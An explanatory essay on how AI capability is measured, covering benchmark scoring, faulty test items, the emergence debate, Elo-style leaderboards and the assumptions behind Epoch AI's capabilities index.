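Dan Hendrycks and colleagues take human psychology as their starting point in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, into ten components worth ten points each. Their scores for two OpenAI models, released in 2023 and 2025, were:

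| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total because it shows that GPT-5 had caught up with educated adults in mathematics and writing but had no lasting memory of new experiences. GPT-5 also did at least as well as GPT-4 on every component, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

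The totals are much less secure. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the components equally to reward breadth, which is sensible but not a finding about intelligence. If mathematics carried half the weight and the other nine components shared the rest equally, the totals would be 33% and 76%. If memory storage carried half, they would be 15% and 32%. Interpreting GPT-5's 57% as 57% of the way to AGI relies on the chosen weights and assumes that each missing point is equally hard to gain. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% and still be badly impaired.

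They also treat search tools and very long prompts as workarounds for missing memory and give them no credit as memory. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter depends on help of this general kind. Someone who wants to know whether a model has a human-like mind may prefer the stricter rule, but an employer who wants a job done has little reason to care where the memory is.

### Theories behind a test score

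Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even a percentage score on a simple test depends on a theory of what capability is. They describe five such theories, all developed for human test-takers. The simplest treats capability as the average score, with random error added. Item response theory gives more credit for success on harder questions. A third theory divides capability into separate skills, and a fourth adds links between skills, so that mastering one may depend on another. The fifth also considers how long the test-taker needs.

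The same answer can mean different things under these theories. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. If a model gets it wrong, its average falls under the first theory, while under the third, an evaluator checks its other answers for evidence of which of the two skills it lacks.

Jo and Wilson applied the first four theories to seven small open models, using eight kinds of task with each question worded in several ways. The average-score theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differed. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, yet item response theory assigned it a lower ability on the task with easier questions. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. One attributed poor answers about film recommendations to weak social reasoning, because it included no other skill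 that could explain them. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, attributed much of the poor performance to that, and rated the models' social reasoning markedly higher.

Jo and Wilson conclude that the theories define different constructs, whose scores "are not directly comparable". An ability of 1.5 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 70%, and the result for social reasoning shows that even two scores with the same name may not measure the same thing. But the experiment was small, and the agreement on rankings should reassure anyone who only wants to know which model is ahead.

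Jo and Wilson accept that developers may use a benchmark simply because it helps them build better products. But they argue that people also quote the scores for other purposes, such as supporting claims about scientific progress, and that the benchmark's assumptions matter for those uses.

### Humans and AI on one line

A popular kind of graph shows intelligence as a single line, with animals near the bottom, humans further up and AI climbing past them. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, argues that no such line makes sense. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The model could program and write in dozens of languages, but took hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game. No human has ever had that mixture of abilities, so the author sees no sensible way to rank the model relative to people.

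The argument requires only that the AI be better at some tasks and the person at others. Their ranking then depends on how much each task counts. The argument doesn't depend on any particular failure, so it holds even though the examples now look weak. A commenter who gave the same task to OpenAI's o3 model reported that it got the word count right, and another pointed out that counting words is an odd demand to make of a system that processes tokens. One commenter found the same difficulty in ranking animals, since a chimpanzee probably beats most people at judging which branches will get it safely across the treetops.

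The best defence of the graph came from a commenter who agreed that current abilities are uneven, but argued that a single line would describe the overall change well enough if AI went from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything within five years. The line does work at the two extremes, because a system that is better than humans at everything ranks above them however the abilities are weighted, and the reverse holds for one that is worse at everything. Between those extremes, the ranking depends on the weights, so a dot labelled "you are here" reflects the weights chosen by whoever drew it. Some statistical work suggests that a single factor underlies much of the variation in language models' test scores. That would help to rank models against one another, but putting humans on the same line requires evidence that the same factor orders both humans and models.

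## Scoring tests and head-to-head contests

The most common capability score is the percentage of test questions a system answers correctly. People can also set two systems against each other and count the wins, as chess federations do with players. Both methods start with counts, and how people convert those counts into a score affects how far apart two systems seem.

### Guessing and hard tests

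On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, it can expect:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on it and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Solving for *k* gives about 57% for Chinchilla and 25% for GPT-3. Chinchilla's score is about one and a half times GPT-3's, but the estimated share of questions it could answer without guessing is more than twice as large. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out two options has a one-in-two chance of guessing right, instead of one in four.

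Guessing earns about zero on a test without multiple choice, and most systems can score zero if the test is very hard. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Because those four all scored zero, the results don't show how they rank, and Astra's score can't be expressed as a multiple of theirs.

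### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks taken from real open-source software. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 after paying engineers to remove unfair tasks. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tasks were limiting the scores.

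OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the description. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

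The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the practical ceiling. The slowdown in scores was therefore poor evidence that AI progress was slowing.

Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen the material before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. It had apparently recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions from memory. The total score combines the losses from faulty tests with the gains from prior exposure, so it can't be used to measure the size of either effect.

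OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken. Human engineers put the share at 34.1%, and OpenAI settled on about 30%.

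If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. But if OpenAI's estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of them. One likely reason is lax tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers found this fault more often than the AI agents did. An independent audit would be welcome, because OpenAI sells coding models and so has an interest in which tests people use. But OpenAI has published examples from SWE-bench Verified that any programmer can check.

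### The saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, draws on short research projects by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem no AI had solved before, as the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them.

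The test changed during those months. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an original estimate that 7% of all FrontierMath problems had errors, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the old version had marked the right answer wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* is from the old version and GPT-5.6 Sol's later 83.0% is from the new one, so the revision may explain part of the gap.

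OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, object that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept their partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. It was reasonable to suspect that OpenAI had trained on them, but later results don't support this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it couldn't.

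FrontierMath also marks only the final answer, so a model can earn full credit with a shortcut it can't justify. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His account is good evidence, but it covers only one problem. On FrontierMath Erdős, where a computer checks the whole proof, Astra solved two of 68 problems.

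### Points, odds and long tasks

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise from 50% to 55% and one from 90% to 95% are both five percentage points, but the first raises the odds from 1 to 1.2 and the second from 9 to 19, a 2.1-fold increase.

The revised Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and the scores of three leading models fit a run of equal gains:

| Model | Problems solved, of 41 | Score | Odds of success |
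|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 83% | 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 | 90% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 98% | 40 |

Each model solved three more problems than the one above it. The odds rose 1.9-fold and then 4.3-fold, so progress looks steady in points but accelerating in odds. But Astra's odds depend heavily on a single problem. They would have been 19.5 with one more failure and infinite with one fewer.

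Whether percentage points or odds are more useful depends on what successes and failures are worth. If every solved problem earns $100, a five-point gain is worth the same anywhere on the scale. If an engineer has to repair every failure, going from 90% to 95% halves the work, while going from 50% to 55% reduces it by a tenth.

Long tasks stretch the top of the scale further. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step is right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of success is then the step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps:

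| Accuracy per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 70% barely changes the ten-step score, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases the score from about a third to nine-tenths. A model that corrects its own mistakes would score higher.

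### The dispute over sudden abilities

The ten-step column helps explain a long-running argument about whether AI models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. If dangerous abilities appear this way, developers might get no warning.

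In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, a test of adding long numbers that accepts only the exact sum gives no credit for nine right digits out of ten. If the chance of getting each digit right climbs steadily with model size, the score for exact sums stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply, as in the table. When they scored the same outputs with measures that give partial credit, most of the sharp jumps became smooth curves.

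Small tests make this problem worse because they can miss weak abilities. A model with a 0.1% chance of getting each sum exactly right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

The most direct reply came in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which tested copies of models saved at different stages of training on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark. It scored them by right and wrong answers and by two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. On all three measures, performance took off only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level, so a continuous score doesn't always smooth the jump away. Still, a point at which improvement begins is a weaker finding than a leap from inability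 to mastery.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also reports breaks in performance that appear whatever the metric, on tasks such as modular arithmetic (like adding hours on a clock face). It questions the index Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence, which divides the total gain by the median step from one model to the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total gain of 85 points and a median step of 10, so the index is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

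Partial credit can also be the wrong measure, as when calculating a bank balance, which is useless if only nine of its ten digits are right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that the choice of metric depends on what counts as mastering the task.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is some evidence of a real reorganisation in small models, but average word length is very different from the ability to do a task.

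*Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the matter as contested in October 2026. On the results so far, a jump in a pass-or-fail score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, because steady improvement can produce the same curve. By the sensible standard in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence becomes stronger if the jump survives a change of metric, prompt and selection of questions, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

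People who plan for misuse should still take the jumps seriously. If a cyberattack needs ten correct steps, a smooth rise in accuracy on each step can make the whole attack practical quite suddenly. Testing the steps separately would give earlier warning than waiting for the first complete success.

### Bradley-Terry strengths and Elo ratings

In a head-to-head contest the opponent takes the place of the test. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, *s*, and predicts:

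chance that A beats B = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

A player of strength 3 should beat a player of strength 1 three times out of four, because the odds of winning equal the ratio of their strengths, 3 to 1.

Strength measures winning odds on a ratio scale. A strength of zero means losing to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles that player's odds against every opponent. Multiplying all the strengths by the same number changes no prediction, so only the unit is arbitrary. The results can also contradict the model. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has 3 to 1 against C, the model predicts that A has 6 to 1 against C. Three players who each beat the next in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, would contradict that kind of prediction.

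Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same strengths on a logarithmic scale:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(*s*) + a constant

The prediction then depends only on the difference between the two ratings, *R*_A and *R*_B:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
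| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

Every extra 100 points between two Elo ratings multiplies the higher-rated side's odds by 1.8, so equal gaps mean the same anywhere on the scale. The zero is arbitrary, as in Celsius, which makes Elo an interval scale, and ratios of ratings aren't meaningful. A chess player rated 2,800 has twice the rating of one rated 1,400, but the odds in the stronger player's favor are more than 3,000 to 1.

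Even a true ratio of winning odds depends on the contest. Suppose one player wins 60% of single games, which is odds of 1.5. If a match goes to whoever wins more of nine games, the same player wins 73% of matches, which is odds of about 2.8. By this measure, lengthening the match raises the stronger player from 1.5 to about 2.8 times as strong as the other, although neither player's skill has changed.

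This matters little to anyone who only wants to know who wins in a given format. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that ratings work well for games because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. He has doubts even about chess. The best programs never lose to people, largely because they never make clear mistakes, but few would call them infinitely better players. Outside games, the difference between winning and being good is larger. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it 1,000 times better at programming.

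### Six out of ten against four out of ten

The same method works for an ordinary test if each question counts as an opponent and each right answer as a win. A student who gets 6 out of 10 has odds of 6 to 4, or 1.5, and one who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 4 to 6, or about 0.67. The first student's score is 1.5 times the second's, but the first student's odds are 2.25 times as high.

If the questions within each test are equally hard and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the same two students would be expected to score as follows on an easier and a harder test:

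| Test | Stronger student | Weaker student | Ratio of scores | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Hard | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 |

A good reason to prefer odds to scores is that the ratio of odds stays the same however hard the test is, while the ratio of scores changes with difficulty. Item response theory extends the method to real tests, which mix easy and hard questions.

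Neither number measures how much better one student is at mathematics, since even the 2.25 is only a ratio of their odds of answering questions like these correctly. Ten questions may not even be enough to identify the better student, because two students who each have a 50% chance of getting each question right will finish two or more marks apart about half the time.

### Preference leaderboards

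Some leaderboards rank chatbots by votes. On Arena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. A rating therefore measures how often visitors prefer a model's answers to those of other models, on the requests they choose to type. This is useful to a company that wants people to like its chatbot.

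Head-to-head votes show which answers people prefer, but they are a weaker guide to whether the answers are right, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Even a small preference for one style can also raise a model's ranking. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer answers and 10% of voters always choose the longer one. That model gets those votes and half of the rest, or 55% in total, which puts it 35 Elo points ahead.

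Developers can exploit this. In April 2025, Meta advertised an Arena rating for its new Llama 4 Maverick model that came from an experimental version tuned for chat, not the version it released. Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was talking about benchmarks in general. Branford and Kraft accept that widespread deliberate cheating is hard to prove.

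A developer can also gain from luck alone. Suppose it privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically shifts each rating by about 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, and the developer will want to publish that one. A leaderboard can limit the problem by publishing the results of every version it tests and by rating only models that the public can use.

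A company choosing a chatbot can run its own contest by having staff compare unlabelled answers to requests from their own work. If one model wins 60 of 100 comparisons, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which is a lead of about 70 Elo points. Allowing for the margin of error, its win rate is roughly 50% to 70%, so 100 comparisons are barely enough to show that the staff prefer it.

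## Combining many tests into one index

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, while the leading models of 2025 would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Two models released a few years apart may therefore have no informative test in common. Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which infers one score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The ECI ranks models well, but a one-point gap represents the same difference in ability across the scale only under assumptions that the data can't confirm.

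### Linking tests through shared models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the research and employs two of the five researchers, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The method adapts item response theory, which test designers developed so that they could compare students who had taken different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

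expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The benchmark's discrimination, *α*, sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The link function, σ, is the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Here it is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives 50% when the two are equal.

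The formula can also be used to calculate the gap between capability and difficulty from a score. If the discrimination is 1, the gap is ln(score/(1 − score)). In an example from *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another scores 27%. The first model's capability is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above the benchmark's difficulty. The second model's is about 1 unit below it, so the models are about 3 units apart.

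If one model has taken two tests, its scores can be used to compare models that have taken only one of them. Suppose both tests have a discrimination of 1, and model B scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. B's capability is then 1 unit above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 2 units harder. If model A scores 50% on the easy test and model C scores 50% on the hard one, C is 2 units more capable than A, although they have no test in common.

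Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores close to the real ones. It estimates 253 numbers this way, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

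Standard item response theory uses the answers to individual questions. Developers often don't publish those, so Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one long question. This makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without adding any new data.

The predictions are still fairly good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they account for 81% of the variation on average. The errors follow a pattern of specialisation, which a single number can't show. Several of Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

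### An arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination doesn't change the predictions either. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, and whoever builds the index has to choose both.

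Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead fixed these two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, so neither percentage shows how much more capable it is. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless and recommends using them only to compare models.

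Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the different fitting procedure that the public index now uses. The procedure gives each model a range of plausible values and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information.

Epoch AI illustrates discrimination with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI. WeirdML, a coding test, has a discrimination of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, has a discrimination of 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

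### Scores and the pace of progress

With these figures, the formula can also convert an ECI value into a predicted score on each of the two benchmarks. The table shows these predictions for some of the leading models, alongside their ECI values from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 18% | 2% |
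| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed | 23% | 4% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 80% | 97% |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within 1.5 points of it, and the four intervals overlap almost completely. The index can be used to identify these models as a leading group, but not to determine which of them is best.

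According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The rise sped up at roughly the time developers began to release reasoning models, which reason before they answer. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of these, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

The earlier pace is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimated it by extending its data back to December 2021, but warns that values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Even GPT-4's interval is 9 points wide, more than a year's progress at the earlier pace.

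Ho and colleagues had already looked for a speed-up with a program that searches for a bend in the trend. It found one in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of a doubling. They also ran the program on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend treating a detected speed-up as a reason to investigate further, and combining it with other evidence.

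Other checks were more reassuring. When they dropped random groups of benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times, the pace of progress since 2023 was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to their main estimate of 0.55. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their publicity with other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicized ones, which is less than three months' progress at the usual pace and could easily have arisen by chance. This is some evidence that developers aren't mostly training for the tests.

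People already use the trend to judge individual companies. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up. The website Globaia reports that the assessment used a benchmark trend from Anthropic's own version of the index.

### The assumed curve sets the intervals

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the link function, not the data, determines the size of these steps.

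With a discrimination of 1, the logistic curve makes the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% about equal, at one unit each. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. On such a line, capability rises in proportion to the score:

| Rise in score | Gain with the logistic curve | Gain with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 |
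| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.3 |

Three models with these successive scores would show steady progress under one assumption and slowing progress under the other. The data give little reason to prefer either assumption. The logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the real scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and the two predicted scores the researchers had held back about equally well.

Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall trend, and he is probably right, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another's range, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. He also found that the models' ranks correlate with their ECI values at about 0.97, so a chart of either would look much the same. But a high correlation doesn't show that the intervals are right. Ranks are a bad measure of pace, since a company that released a hundred tiny upgrades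 separately would climb a hundred places, while one that combined them into a single release would climb one.

A more serious assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Suppose a new generation of models raises the top score from 27% to 73%. That is a gain of 2 units on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, but only 1 unit if the discrimination is 2. The fitting program distinguishes these cases using scores from models tested on several benchmarks, but only by assuming that all the curves have the same shape. Real benchmarks follow that shape more or less closely.

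Without this assumption, the statistical model becomes something like Mokken scaling, a form of item response theory that requires only that better test-takers do better on every question. It can rank the AI models but can't determine the distances between them. This objection is mathematical and doesn't depend on doubts about particular benchmarks.

Intelligence tests have the same difficulty. Traditional IQ scoring ranks people and then spreads the ranks along a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The scoring method therefore makes the gap between 85 and 100 equal to the gap between 130 and 145. Epoch AI likens the ECI to an IQ test. Lewis thinks a closer comparison is joining tests for different school years into one long scale. Depending on the method, children's progress can appear to speed up or slow down as they get older. Epoch AI also has much less data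 than school testers, who may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

The intervals are still useful for predicting a new model's score on an existing benchmark, because the formula uses ECI points to make that prediction. But they describe differences in predicted test performance, and nothing in the fit measures how impressive those differences are. Epoch AI accepts part of this when it warns that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the ECI.

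Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of the leading researchers on the original paper, commented on a draft of Lewis's post. Epoch AI has not replied in the comments under the published version. One commenter claims that practically everyone who works on such metrics agrees with Lewis.

### The jumps to GPT-4 and GPT-5

When Ho and colleagues included older models in their fit, they were surprised to find a larger jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. The GPT-3 model in their data scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62, and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 2.61. The second jump (0.99) is about 1.6 times the first (0.61), though they describe it as possibly twice as large.

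Ho and colleagues suggest two explanations. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users saw the improvement in smaller steps. The index values for older models are also less reliable, because few early models were tested on the same benchmarks as later ones. The index might therefore be right and people's impressions wrong, or better data might bring the two closer together.

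Lewis thinks the mismatch with people's impressions may not need explaining, because there is no reason to expect a match if the intervals come from the modelling assumptions. For example, taking the logarithm of the three scores keeps the models in the same order but makes the two jumps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48.

More data could correct a poor estimate of GPT-3's position, but it couldn't show that a unit near GPT-3 is as impressive as a unit near GPT-5. That would require evidence from outside the index, such as a separate scale of usefulness on which the two jumps had the same relative sizes as on the index.

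### Did the tests change along with the models?

Lewis also suspects that part of the speed-up since 2024 comes from a change in the tests. Benchmark designers want to tell the current leading models apart, so they choose tasks that those models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as reasoning models, which are especially good at these tasks.

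A change in the mix of tests could make an index rise faster even if models keep improving at the same rate. As a simplified example, suppose that models' knowledge always improves by 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% will rise by 7 points a year. If the tests shift until the weights are reversed, the index will rise by 13 points a year.

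Benchmarks with higher discrimination have more influence on a model's ECI score, though nobody sets the weights by hand. Lewis reran Epoch AI's published code and found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Without the penalty on extreme values, the ratio was about 2.

That fits his suspicion, but it also fits other explanations. The new tests may really be more discriminating, in which case the formula accounts for the difference correctly. Or the older tests may look less discriminating because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. Lewis calls his own case "far from conclusive", and he had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself. His explanation of the speed-up remains a conjecture, unlike his point about the link function.

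Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the speed-up appears in other measures too. It compares eight types of trend, including a single straight line and several accelerating curves, by fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicts later ones. Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons (the lengths of task that models can complete) and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. On all three, a pair of straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

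The finding held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases, which keeps a burst of small releases from being mistaken for faster progress. It is less clear how far the three measures support one another, because they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI acknowledges this and cautions that other skills may not have sped up as much. Lewis thinks the same shift in the tests could have affected all three measures.

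The fourth measure, based on the second version of WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Lewis sees this as modest support for his view, since progress on a single benchmark can't speed up through a change in the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests instead that WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in them.

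Scores from two DeepSeek models are direct evidence that the models themselves changed. The reasoning model R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, while V3, released less than a month earlier, scored 133.1. A gradual shift in the tests can't explain a gap of almost 7 points between models released so close together, though the gap might be smaller on a broader set of skills. To find out, researchers would have to give old and new models the same tasks, covering many skills and a wide range of difficulty. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models.

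### The Rasch model

The strongest case for an interval scale comes from the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory. It gives every question the same discrimination, so only difficulty varies:

odds of a correct answer = e^(ability − difficulty)

One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every question, easy or hard. If one model is 2 units above another, its odds are about 7.4 times as high. This fixed ratio gives the unit a definite meaning. Elo ratings in chess have the same structure, with opponents in place of questions.

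The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks differ in discrimination. The same 10-point ECI gain multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

In principle, researchers could assemble a set of benchmarks with nearly equal discrimination and fit the Rasch model to them. They would then need to check the fit on new data, because a set selected to fit the model will appear to confirm it. If the model still fit, they would have good reason to treat the scores as an interval scale.

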